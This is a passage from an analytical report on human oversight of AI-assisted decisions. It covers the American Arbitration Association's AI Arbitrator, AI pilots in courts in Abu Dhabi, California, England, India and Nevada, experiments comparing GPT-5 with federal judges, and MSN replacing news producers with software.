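Green's critics can reply that many of the failures above come from badly designed jobs. Nobody could review a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so Cigna's system shows little about what a doctor with ten minutes and the patient's file would do. On this view, institutions should give reviewers enough time, ask for their judgement before showing them the machine's, let them overrule it in either direction, and test them with planted errors. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

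Some evidence supports giving reviewers more time. US patent examiners scrutinised applications less closely when they had fewer hours, although no AI was involved. The Spanish forensic doctors also had more information and a different role, so their results don't isolate the effect of extra time.

Agudo recommends that people state their decision before they see the AI's. Everett's trial compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion, and both improved accuracy overall compared with conventional resources. But this does not show that deciding first protects people from wrong advice. The experiment with 46 doctors suggests that the protection is limited, because its measure of resistance counts doctors who gave up their own correct answer. Judging every case independently would also take most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An office could ask for independent judgments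 in a random sample of cases, which would at least show how often people and the machine disagree.

Reviewers' authority to overrule AI is difficult to study in a laboratory, because participants don't have managers who discourage them from overruling it. The Polish and Spanish cases show what can go wrong when reviewers lack that authority, but not how much would change if they had it. Arbitrators who sign AI drafts are in a stronger position than job centre advisers, because they have the formal power to rewrite everything and their own reputations depend on the result.

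Airports routinely test luggage screeners by using software to insert images of fake weapons into X-rays. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends something similar for automated decisions, but none of the Polish, Spanish or American figures comes from such a test. Fifty planted errors would be enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 60% of errors from those who catch 10%, since the first group would usually score between 46% and 74%. At 20 minutes each, the 50 cases would take reviewers about 17 hours. The office would have to remove the planted cases before they reached a real applicant, and make them hard enough that reviewers could not learn to recognise them. It would also have to decide in advance what to do if reviewers caught only five, since the likely remedy, more time per case, would take far more staff time than the test.

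## AI-drafted awards at the American Arbitration Association

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which two parties agree to let a neutral outsider settle their dispute. Courts normally enforce the outsider's decision, called an award, without reconsidering who was right. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a US non-profit that has run such cases since 1926, launched the AI Arbitrator, a service in which an AI system drafts the award and a human arbitrator revises and signs it. According to Mayer Brown (2025), no major arbitration institution had used AI to generate awards before.

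The service takes only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without witnesses. Before it opened, a single arbitrator typically handled such small disputes for a fixed fee (Evenchik, Brauer and Martin, 2025, *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*).

### One claim, from filing to award

Suppose a roofer did $18,000 of extra work on a warehouse and the main contractor refuses to pay. Their contract requires a signed order for any extra work, but the roofer has only an email from the site manager telling him to go ahead.

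The roofer files the claim online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the arbitrator's pay. The contractor then has ten business days to accept the process. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties consent to have the AI system "make a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews and finalises. If the contractor refuses, the roofer gets the $2,500 back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if their contract provides for it.

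Both sides upload their arguments and evidence. The system summarises them, and each party checks the summaries. If the system has left out the email, the roofer will probably notice. This is a useful check, because he knows the facts and has $18,000 at stake.

The system also picks the human arbitrator from the association's roster. Few arbitrators are available for this work; the association's *AI Arbitrator* web page listed nine in mid-2026. If a party objects to the choice, for example because of bias, the system appoints someone else.

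Next, the system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit, and analyses each one for the arbitrator to comment on. Finally, it drafts an award with brief reasons, damages and costs. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and must normally issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments on the summaries. The parties never see the system's analyses or its draft. After the award, they can ask the arbitrator to correct a typing or calculation error, but not to reconsider the decision.

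An arbitrator used to read the file, work out what the dispute was about, weigh the evidence and write the reasons. The AI system now makes a first attempt at each of these tasks, and the arbitrator reviews the result. Gorer (2026) warns in *AI Arbitration* that the arbitrator's job could shift from original reasoning to "post-hoc validation".

The roofer's case shows where that might matter. Suppose he mentions in one line of his submission that the contractor twice paid for earlier extra work approved only by email, and he attaches the invoices. Those payments could count for more than the missing signature, because they suggest the contractor had stopped insisting on signed orders. A good current model may well spot this, perhaps more reliably than a tired arbitrator on a fixed fee. But if the draft presents the invoices as background, the arbitrator has to go back to the file to see why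 they matter. The rules allow the arbitrator to do that but do not require any minimum amount of reading.

### What the system learned from

The association trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) puts the number of awards at more than 1,500 and reports that the association built the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. Two lawyers in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025) instead cite about 1,400 documents-only cases from a recent two-year period.

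Learning from past awards should make new ones more predictable, but it can also pass on past arbitrators' habits. Daniel Guadalupe, another contributor, asks whether the system might favour owners over contractors in home improvement disputes if past arbitrators did. Omer Er worries that it could suppress legal arguments that do not appear in the old awards. Human arbitrators' habits vary, but a single system drafts every award in this service, so any bias would affect all of them until an arbitrator corrected it.

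### Projected savings

The association has promised savings since before the service opened, but the figures vary. Sinnott, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reported one of the more optimistic estimates in November 2025. *AI Arbitrator* (2025), the association's October overview, gave lower figures for time savings and attributed them to "early testing".

| Where the projection appears | Time saved | Cost saved |
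|---|---|---|
| American Arbitration Association, October 2025 | 20–25% | 35% or more |
| Sinnott, November 2025 | 20–35% | 30–50% |
| Er and colleagues (Richman and Sabbath), December 2025 | 25–30% | 30–50% |
| Akin, February 2026 | 60–75 days cut to 30–45 | 35% or more |
| American Arbitration Association, mid-2026 | 20–25% | 35–45% |

Cutting the time from 60–75 days to 30–45 saves 40% to 50%, about twice the 20–25% that the association advertises and Akin also reports. By mid-2026 the association was calling its figures "early results" on its website, but the time saving was the same as in the overview it had published before the service opened, so the figures are best treated as projections.

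The 30-to-45-day projection looks ambitious under the rules. After the contractor responds, the roofer has ten business days to submit his case, the contractor has ten to answer and the roofer has ten to reply. With five more for the award, that comes to 35 business days, or seven weeks, not counting time for comments on the summaries. The AI system can shorten the arbitrator's work, but the parties would also have to file early to meet the projection.

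The fee also limits the arbitrator's time. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, $2,500 would pay for a little over six hours, even if the association kept none of it. That may be plenty for the roofer's email and invoices, but it would be too little for an arbitrator to read all of a thick file and then check the AI's analysis.

In the discussion by Er and colleagues, Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath point out the resulting dilemma. If arbitrators analyse the evidence themselves, the AI draft may save little time, but if they don't, they are more likely to miss errors. The permit office faced the same choice between spending 20 minutes and spending one. The draft could still save time on writing the award, which takes hours even after the arbitrator has decided the case.

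### Few takers so far

In February 2026 the service had one case on its docket, according to The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges*. As of March it had not issued an award, which Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) attributes partly to the need for both parties to consent. Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) found that many lawyers were excited about the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it. At the end of May its scope was still narrow, according to KJK's *AAA ICDR Introduces an AI Arbitrator* (2026).

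The slow start is weak evidence about whether people accept AI judgement. Lovén suggested counting how many people choose a human-only service when they can, and so far nearly everyone has. But if 30% of claimants and 30% of respondents were willing to try the AI service, and their preferences were unrelated, both sides would agree in only 9% of cases. A contractor who owes money may refuse because a faster decision would mean paying sooner. A lawyer may like the tool but not want a client's award to be the test case in court.

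The association has tried to build confidence with a Resolution Simulator, which produces a non-binding result from one party's submission. In April the law firm Dechert reported that the simulator would cover commercial as well as construction disputes from June, and that the AI Arbitrator would expand to other disputes later in the year. In mid-2026 the association's website still offered the AI Arbitrator only for construction disputes. Bridget McCormack, the chief executive who had promoted the project, was due to step down on 2 October, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*.

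The website doesn't give the number of awards or an override rate. If cases arrive, the association could publish one rate for changes to the winner or the amount awarded and another for changes to the wording, without identifying any party. A combined rate would be high for an arbitrator who rewords every paragraph but never changes a result.

### Whose decision is it?

A losing party could argue that the AI system, rather than the arbitrator, decided the case. In a dispute between two American companies, the loser would usually raise that argument under the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. If the winner had to collect money abroad, the loser could raise it under the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which most countries enforce foreign awards. Akin says the loser could object under the treaty that the award was not "made by arbitrators", or that enforcing it would violate the public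 policy of the country where the winner wants to collect.

The association's main answer is that a person signs every award and can rewrite all of it. Richman and Sabbath note that French and Emirati law require a human arbitrator, and the AAA service has one. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, and few people think the clerks decided those cases. The comparison with clerks is imperfect because a judge often tells the clerk which side should win before the clerk starts writing, whereas this system proposes both the result and the reasons.

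American courts also have little power to review awards. They can set one aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, committed misconduct or was biased, but they generally cannot examine the reasoning. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, doubts that even one invented citation would be enough to set an award aside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). In the same article, Amy Schmitz of Ohio State University says it is questionable whether an award is enforceable if no human signs it.

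Courts have begun to see related disputes, though neither of the two best-known cases involved the AAA's system. In the first, LaPaglia accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his claim against the games company Valve. According to SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, the arbitrator issued a 29-page award over the Christmas holidays, 15 days after the final briefs, and LaPaglia alleged that it contained facts not in the record. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) was sceptical, partly because his evidence included ChatGPT output rating the award as likely AI-generated. In December 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the AI question.

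In April 2026, a Quebec court annulled an arbitral award after finding that the arbitrator had "delegated part of his decision-making power" to AI, according to Lapierre, Rollat and Byk Giroux's *When AI Hallucinates the Law* (2026). The operator of a care home and the association representing it had claimed about C$1.2 million from the public health authority, and the arbitrator had rejected the claim as too late. AI had invented every legal citation in the award, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). The court told the parties to choose a new arbitrator.

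The court did not object to AI assistance as such. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* explains that the false citations mattered because the arbitrator's reasoning depended on them and he had not checked them, and that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide. That expectation applies less directly to the roofer and the contractor, who agreed to a preliminary decision by AI, but they also agreed that a human would review it. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would break the procedure they chose, and the New York Convention also allows courts to refuse enforcement for that.

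Proving it would be the harder problem. In Quebec, invented citations revealed the arbitrator's use of AI. An AI draft with accurate citations would not contain that evidence, and signs of AI writing would prove nothing in a service where AI writes every draft. The parties do not see the draft, so they cannot compare it with the award, and under the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. In Law360 (2025), the arbitration lawyers Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler predict that challenges will probably depend on matters such as whether the arbitrator exercised independent judgement. They think a clear record of human oversight would make courts more comfortable. The association could save each draft and a log of the arbitrator's work, and show them to a judge when a party challenges an award.

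California may settle part of the question by statute. On 1 September 2026 its legislature approved a bill on the use of generative AI by lawyers and arbitrators, according to Internet For Lawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI*. An earlier version barred arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, and Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* expected this to make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. On 2 October GovBuddy's *SB 574* page still described the bill as a proposed law that would ban delegating decisions to AI. The association says on its website that the system does not decide cases, but that position may be hard to defend in California because the association's own rules refer to a "preliminary decision". Horton thinks a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

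### What consent changes

The roofer and the contractor can each refuse the AI process and have a person decide their case from the start. Australians who received a Robodebt demand had no such option, and a defendant in a public court usually cannot choose how the judge works. Because the parties must consent, the association also has a reason to make the service good. It has barely begun to attract cases, and a bad reputation would discourage parties from using it.

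The roofer's realistic alternative may be to write off the $18,000. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, two of the lawyers in the discussion by Er and colleagues, point out that many small construction claims are uneconomic to pursue in full. Gorer, however, is concerned that people with small claims will get AI while those with large ones continue to get extensive human deliberation. Both could happen. A cheap decision is better than none for people who could not have afforded a hearing, but worse than what others would have had if an arbitrator had read their whole file.

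Consent means less when one side writes the contract. Many people accept arbitration clauses when they take a job or open an account, without negotiating or even reading them. According to Bloomberg Government, the association expects eventually to extend the tool to consumer and employment disputes, and Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can agree to use it before any dispute arises. An employer could then put the AI process into its standard contract, and a worker with a claim for unpaid wages would have consented to it on their first day. The association could prevent this by asking both sides again after a dispute arises and letting the worker refuse without penalty.

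## AI in public courts, from Abu Dhabi to England

People in a public court can lose their home or their freedom, and unlike the two sides in an arbitration, they usually cannot refuse AI. Several court systems used or tested AI in 2026. Their officials generally promise that a judge will still make the decision, but they are much vaguer about what AI does before then.

### Abu Dhabi's platform

The Abu Dhabi Judicial Department, which runs the emirate's courts, has the most ambitious project. In September 2026 it began operating the first phase of its AI Judicial Platform, according to Emarat Al Youm's *«قضاء أبوظبي» تبدأ التشغيل الفعلي للمرحلة الأولى من منصة الذكاء الاصطناعي القضائية* (2026). The department plans to extend the platform to every stage of a court case over 18 months. Officials call it the world's first integrated system of its kind, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle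 East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* notes that nobody has independently verified this claim.

The platform helps judges and legal staff make decisions, and the department expects it to make their work faster, more accurate and more consistent. In its July announcement, carried in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026), the department promised "an integrated suite of smart solutions". The phrase could cover anything from transcribing hearings to drafting judgments.

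The same announcement promised "full human supervision and validation" without defining it. The phrase could describe a judge who reads the whole file, reaches a view and then compares it with the platform's, or one who skims an AI draft and approves it. These differ as much as the 20-minute and one-minute reviews in the permit office.

Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department reviews AI initiatives to advance judicial, notary services* (2026) reports that in June the department's undersecretary, Yousef Saeed Al Abri, listed more routine services that it delivers "without human intervention". When someone pays a fine, the system issues the order that lifts a travel ban or cancels an arrest warrant. It also processes requests to the criminal courts and the public prosecution, removes restrictions once a debtor has paid, pays creditors, and handles all tenancy-related requests to open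 an enforcement file, the step that starts collection.

Many of these are good candidates for automation. Suppose a man learns at the airport that an unpaid fine has put him under a travel ban. He pays by phone, the system lifts the ban, and he catches his flight. Having a clerk check the payment first would mostly add delay. The decision depends only on whether the money has arrived, so fixed rules could probably handle it without modern AI.

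Opening an enforcement file is different because it begins an action against somebody. Suppose a landlord asks the court to collect 40,000 dirhams in rent, but the tenant has already paid 15,000 in cash. A system that checks only the landlord's paperwork will open a file for the full amount. This error matters more if the court restricts the tenant's bank account before giving them a hearing. Michigan's unemployment agency gave people a right to protest, but many never learned that they needed to use it.

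The department processed more than 223,000 electronic applications in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zawya's *ADJD achieves 405% increase in digital attestations during Q1 2026*. If a clerk spent five minutes on each, the work would occupy about 44 full-time staff. This is only an illustration, because the total does not show how many applications were processed without human involvement.

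A backlog can hardly be the main motive for the new platform, since the average case in 2025 took 39 days at first instance and 26 days on appeal, according to Gulf News' *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launched 108 initiatives to eliminate government bureaucracy*. These figures are a baseline for speed, but the department has not published comparable figures for human involvement. It has not disclosed how often judges change the platform's output, whether staffing has changed, or how a litigant can challenge AI's part in a case.

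The platform is supposed to cover all stages of litigation, including appeals. If the same system summarises a file for the trial judge and later for the appeal judges, they may all miss the same document. The department could check for this by having appeal judges work from the original file in a random sample of cases. Appeals average 26 days, so it could have the first results within a few months.

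### California's AI clerk

In California, it is unclear whose cases AI is working on. CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026) revealed in May that the superior courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties were testing a tool from the company Learned Hand. The tool uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to write research memos and draft orders, work that judges' research attorneys normally do.

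Riverside is paying $10,000 for its test and has given seven attorneys access, mostly for research memos. Los Angeles has a contract worth about $314,000. Six of its judges and their attorneys use the tool to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, which are provisional decisions that parties can argue against.

Both courts refused to tell CalMatters whether the people suing there know about the tests. A spokesperson for the Los Angeles court said it tests the tool on motions that judges have already decided, separately from live cases. If so, the secrecy does little harm for now, since the tool cannot change those decisions. But the contract also allows tests on live cases, and the courts' policies require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document. A judge who rewrote one paragraph of an AI draft would apparently not have to tell anyone.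 Without that disclosure, the losing party could not argue that the judge relied too heavily on the tool.

Testing on old motions is a sensible start because the court can compare the AI draft with the judge's actual decision. However, these tests cannot show how seeing the draft first would affect a judge's decision. One Los Angeles judge, who spoke anonymously, feared that courts would "get stuck to that initial analysis". To check this, the court would have to give drafts to some judges but not others, and include drafts with known mistakes.

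The anonymous judge's objection concerned petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, which lets prisoners challenge a conviction or sentence that they believe racial bias affected. At a lunch in March, two senior judges told colleagues that the tool could one day help with these petitions. According to a judge who was there, it would produce tentative decisions on whether to reject a petition or let it proceed. The court's executive officer and Learned Hand's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, denied any such plan, though the court confirmed that the contract permits this use. The contract also covers motions to exclude evidence from criminal trials.

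Klapper argues that courts could not hire people fast enough to keep up with their growing caseloads, and that a machine's bias is at least testable. Learned Hand tests for bias and accuracy but had not published the results. Testing is a good answer to people who assume that human judges are impartial, but it will persuade few of them until the results are public.

The correspondence with Riverside shows where courts might want to use the tool next. When Klapper asked which work caused the most trouble, the court suggested that in criminal cases he focus on those with "the largest paper records", and gave death penalty petitions as an example. AI is most useful for long files, which take a person weeks to read, but in a death penalty case a missed page could also do the most harm. Riverside's chief executive said that the court had not decided to expand the test and did not know whether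 expansion was likely.

### England and Wales

Judges in England and Wales are more open about their general approach. On 9 October 2026 they published the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, promising to adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making", with strict safeguards and robust testing. The statement guides senior judges and officials on matters such as pilots, training and transparency. It complements guidance from October 2025, which makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI, emphasised this responsibility in a comment quoted by UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025).

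AI is already an ordinary office tool in English courts. By November 2025 judges had secure versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Courts* (2025). The Master of the Rolls, who heads civil justice, expects AI to enter "every aspect of the work of lawyers and judges", according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026). This is compatible with the position statement, since AI could support every part of a judge's job without formally replacing any of it. But the judge might then no longer do most of the thinking.

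The government is running its own AI pilots in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The Ministry of Justice announced in June that AI assistants would summarise documents, research the law and identify cases that are ready for trial. Ministers hope to save thousands of hours of preparation and reduce the backlog. The ministry said that AI would play no role in judicial decisions, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Andrew Thomas of the Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, replied that AI should aid judges and lawyers, not replace them.

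"No role" is too strong if judges rely on the summaries. Suppose the file in a robbery case contains 900 pages of phone messages, and one message places the main witness in another town. If the summary omits it, the judge still makes every decision, but without knowing about the message. The defence lawyer will probably bring it up. A criminal court has this protection, which the permit office lacked, because both sides have someone looking for anything the summary omits. The protection is weaker when a defendant has no lawyer, or when the lawyers use similar AI summaries.

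Choosing which cases are ready for trial affects how long a defendant waits in prison, so it is more than administration. Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary* explains that guidance for judges has warned against using AI for legal research or analysis, yet the Crown Court trials include research. The warning makes more sense for a general chatbot that may invent cases than for a tool that retrieves real judgments. If the trials show that such a tool works, the judges may need to narrow the warning. Otherwise, staff will be told not to use AI for research while having a government tool built to do it.

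### India's draft rules

India has far stronger reasons to automate its courts than Abu Dhabi does, with more than 56 million cases pending (rawveg, 2026, *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*). But in June 2026, a committee of India's highest court proposed forbidding AI from deciding cases.

The Supreme Court of India's official text, *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026), is a draft and not yet binding. The court first invited comments until 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July, according to the High Court of Uttarakhand's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026). An association of Supreme Court lawyers urged caution in its comments, LiveLaw reported in *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026). In late November, the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described the rules as a draft. Even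 after the court approves a final version, the rules will apply in each court only from the date its chief justice sets.

Under the draft, no court could reach a judgment, order or finding based solely on AI output. AI could not adjudicate or sentence without human involvement, and judges would have to treat its output as advice and evaluate the matter independently. The draft would also ban risk scores for bail, reoffending or witness credibility. No authority could relax these prohibitions, but the Chief Justice could relax most other rules for a particular court or system.

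Outside those limits, the drafters want courts to use more AI. They propose a presumption in favour of adoption, so anyone who refuses to allow a system would have to give written reasons. Permitted uses include translation, legal research, scheduling and deciding which cases come first. Courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially assists with their case, a wider duty than the one in Los Angeles.

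The word "solely" might allow a court to approve an arrangement in which a judge receives an AI draft, evaluates it and signs it, since that judge would not have decided solely on AI output. The draft rules set no minimum time for the evaluation. Reading each of the 56 million pending cases for 20 minutes would take about 11,000 judges a full year, if each had 140 hours a month for the task. At one minute per case, about 560 judges could do it. A judge under pressure to clear the backlog would be tempted to rush the evaluation, and an outsider reading the judgment would have trouble telling whether that had happened.

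Another clause would let officers skip checking an AI output if they record their reasons. For judicial decisions, the duty of independent evaluation should prevail, because it is among the prohibitions that nobody can relax. But the exception could matter for something like a research memo. Unchecked research has already caused trouble in India, where a trial court relied on precedents that AI had invented, according to Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*.

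One of the less noticed proposals would address dependence on AI by requiring every High Court to maintain, and regularly test, a way to continue essential work manually or by other means if an AI system failed. This resembles airlines making pilots practise manual flying. It would give courts a reason to keep people who know how to do the work, provided the tests involve more than reviewing paperwork. The draft also calls for annual public reports on AI systems, audits and incidents, but does not specifically require courts to publish override rates.

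A person harmed by a prohibited use could apply to the court where it happened, and could still pursue any other legal remedy. The applicant would first have to find out that AI had decided the case.

### A lawsuit against a judge in Nevada

In the United States, Phillips, who had a case in a Nevada state court, sued the judge, Parlade, alleging that the judge had relied entirely on AI to issue a ruling, which India's draft would forbid. On 12 August 2026 a federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the lawsuit because of judicial immunity.

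American judges have absolute immunity from civil liability for their judicial acts, even if they make mistakes, exceed their authority or act maliciously. It exists mainly so they can decide cases without fearing that the losing side will sue them personally. It has two exceptions, for acts that are not judicial and for acts in the clear absence of all jurisdiction. Phillips argued that both exceptions applied, because a ruling without human thought could not be a judicial act and a judge had no power to delegate all her decision-making.

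Navarro considered what kind of act the judge had performed, not the thinking behind it. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before that judge, and nothing suggested that the events happened outside her chambers. Phillips had also cited no authority for the claim that the judge lacked all jurisdiction. The lawsuit would have failed even if the allegation was true, and the law professor Eugene Volokh stressed in Reason that the decision did not settle whether it was.

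The decision is therefore not an approval of AI judging, since immunity also protects judges who act maliciously. According to Volokh, a litigant can still appeal within the state courts, ask a higher state court for an order such as a writ of mandamus (which directs a judge to perform a legal duty), or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

Each route has limits. An appeals court mostly asks whether the ruling was right, so a legally correct ruling may stand no matter who or what wrote it. Disciplining the judge may not change the result. A litigant also needs evidence, which is as hard to get as in arbitration because American courts rarely make judges testify about how they reached a decision.

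Some judges disclose that they use AI. One federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, then described the exchange in an opinion, although the answer did not decide the case. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports this example from a lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, who also cited surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI in some way. He expects judges to rely on it more and more, without always admitting it.

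### Judges and models decide the same cases

Posner and the independent researcher Shivam Saran have compared AI models with federal judges by giving the models cases that other researchers had written for judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a mock appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had decided for a study by Spamann and Klöhn. In the case, a general had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether a court could convict him of aiding those crimes without proof that he had specifically directed his help towards them.

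The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received a precedent that required such proof, and others received one that did not. The defendant was either a man who regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. His attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for the sympathetic defendant, and on average they gave the precedent little weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. Law students in a follow-up study had behaved much like GPT-4o. Prompting GPT-4o to decide like an experienced judge did not change its approach.

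The second experiment concerned a car accident, because American judges rarely handle war crimes appeals. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated a study in which Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applied. An injured passenger had suffered $750,000 worth of pain, disfigurement and similar harm. She could recover all of it under Nebraska law, but Kansas capped such damages at $250,000.

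Participants acted as a judge in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the researchers took to mean the state where both the driver and the passenger lived. They also varied the place of the accident and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. This produced eight versions, and GPT-5 decided each one 25 times.

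GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it in 52% of their decisions. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. Only some older models, which did not reason step by step before answering, did slightly worse than the judges. The judges' results varied widely between versions.

| Judge's state | Result the law required | More sympathetic party | Judges who followed the law | GPT-5 |
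|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Full damages | Passenger | 100% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Full damages | Driver | 75% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Capped damages | Passenger | 33% | 100% |
| Wyoming | Capped damages | Driver | 100% | 100% |
| South Dakota | Full damages | Passenger | 54% | 100% |
| South Dakota | Full damages | Driver | 75% | 100% |
| South Dakota | Capped damages | Passenger | 18% | 100% |
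| South Dakota | Capped damages | Driver | 33% | 100% |

Each version had fewer than eight judges on average, so the individual percentages are unreliable, but together they suggest that judges disliked the cap. On a simple average of the four relevant versions, 76% followed the law when it gave the passenger full damages and 46% when it capped them. Sympathy for either party had no statistically significant effect overall.

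Posner and Saran acknowledge that some of these departures may not be mistakes. South Dakota's standard leaves room for judgement, and a judge might reasonably think that the state with the most significant relationship was not the one where both people lived. Wyoming's rule leaves no such room, yet about 23% of the judges in that group, averaged in the same way, departed from it.

The experiments also left out part of a trial judge's job. In both, participants received settled facts in writing and did not have to decide which witness to believe. The 200 runs all used one case, so they show only that GPT-5 is stable on that case. That is still progress. Posner and Saran cite earlier research in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the legal questions when researchers repeated them.

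### Should a judge always follow the rule?

People who value predictability will see GPT-5's record as an obvious improvement. Whether the passenger gains or loses $500,000 should not depend on which judge hears her case. Kansas's elected legislators chose the cap, and a judge who avoids it replaces their decision with a personal one. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, a judge who reliably applies the law strengthens explicit control, because lawmakers can expect their laws to take effect.

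Legal realists, who hold that moral and practical concerns shape what judges do, see a drawback in this, because someone has to notice when a rule produces an unjust result. Fourteen American state supreme courts have struck down damages caps of this kind for violating constitutional rights, which took judges who were willing to question the caps. Posner and Saran argue that if judges' departures from the letter of the law help the law develop and keep the public's acceptance, a perfectly formal AI judge could endanger the rule of law. This matters most where legislators themselves are the danger, because a court that still needs human judges gives some of those judges a chance to refuse.

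The University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a columnist who thought the first experiment revealed either judges' fallibility or their "superior wisdom", and perhaps both. In the car accident case, the judges showed a good deal of fallibility. In one South Dakota version, the law, sympathy for the passenger and dislike of the cap all favored awarding the passenger full damages. Nearly half the judges applied the cap anyway, so the passenger would have been better off with GPT-5. A wish to do justice does not explain the judges' decision.

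Posner himself doubts that AI will replace judges. He observes that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, and that courts belong to a complicated system of hierarchy and political pressure that would be hard to reproduce. Models also learn from published opinions, which present judging as more mechanical than it is. He compared AI's rigidity with that of law students and asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" When a case could go either way, he wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

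*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) raises the related objection that producing the right words is not enough to make a legal interpretation legitimate. It challenges supporters of AI to explain what else is needed. One possible answer is a person who can be questioned, disciplined or removed, and who has to live under the same law. If that person signed a draft without reading it, the requirement would be met only in form.

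A court could try to keep both qualities by having judges decide first, then showing them a model's reading of what the law requires. A judge who still disagreed would explain why in the published ruling. Legislators would learn which rules judges find unjust, appeals courts would see the departures, and the court could publish how often judges override the model. But disagreeing would take an afternoon of writing instead of the moment needed to agree, so judges with long lists of cases might soon stop disagreeing, even when disagreement was warranted.

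## Newsrooms that replaced editors or cut staff alongside automation

The law requires courts to have judges, but publishers can usually let software choose stories and write headlines. British and American news organisations have cut thousands of jobs in recent years, and many adopted AI over the same period. It is hard to tell how many of those jobs were lost because AI took over the work, since the companies were also losing readers and money.

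### MSN's front page

The clearest early case is Microsoft's news site, MSN. In May 2020, Microsoft told about 50 contract news producers in the United States that it would not need them after 30 June. According to The Chronicle, people close to the situation told the press that Microsoft planned to replace the producers with AI. Ingram (2020) reported in *Microsoft to Replace MSN News Production Workers with Artificial Intelligence* that another 27 people in Britain, whom Microsoft had hired through the news agency PA Media, lost their jobs.

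MSN had given up original reporting years earlier and paid other publishers for their stories. The producers looked for trending stories, rewrote headlines, found better photographs and planned what the site would run. They followed strict guidelines for keeping violent or inappropriate material off the front page, according to Gizmodo. Software already did some of this work, which one contractor said had been "semi-automated for a few months".

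Microsoft at first kept its full-time producers, who did similar work. Six weeks later it cut dozens of full-time MSN staff too, many of them senior, according to Government Technology's *Microsoft Moves Away from Human Editors, Shifts to AI*. One of them said the people still overseeing the home page were there mainly to prevent embarrassing mistakes.

In early June, MSN's software illustrated a story about singer Jade Thirlwall's experience of racism with a photograph of Leigh-Anne Pinnock, her bandmate in Little Mix. Both women are mixed-race, and Thirlwall complained publicly. The contractors whose jobs were being cut still had several weeks left to work, so their departure did not cause the error. Human editors also mix up photographs, and a single mistake does not show whether the software did so more often.

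Microsoft said publicly that it was redeploying resources and did not cite AI as the reason. The evidence that software replaced staff is still strong, because MSN continued the same work with fewer people and the contractors could name the tasks that software was taking over. Several contractors doubted that the software would work as well without them, but Microsoft went ahead. The software was much weaker than today's language models, but MSN only had to choose among finished stories, which is easier to automate than reporting them.

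### Three large cuts in 2026

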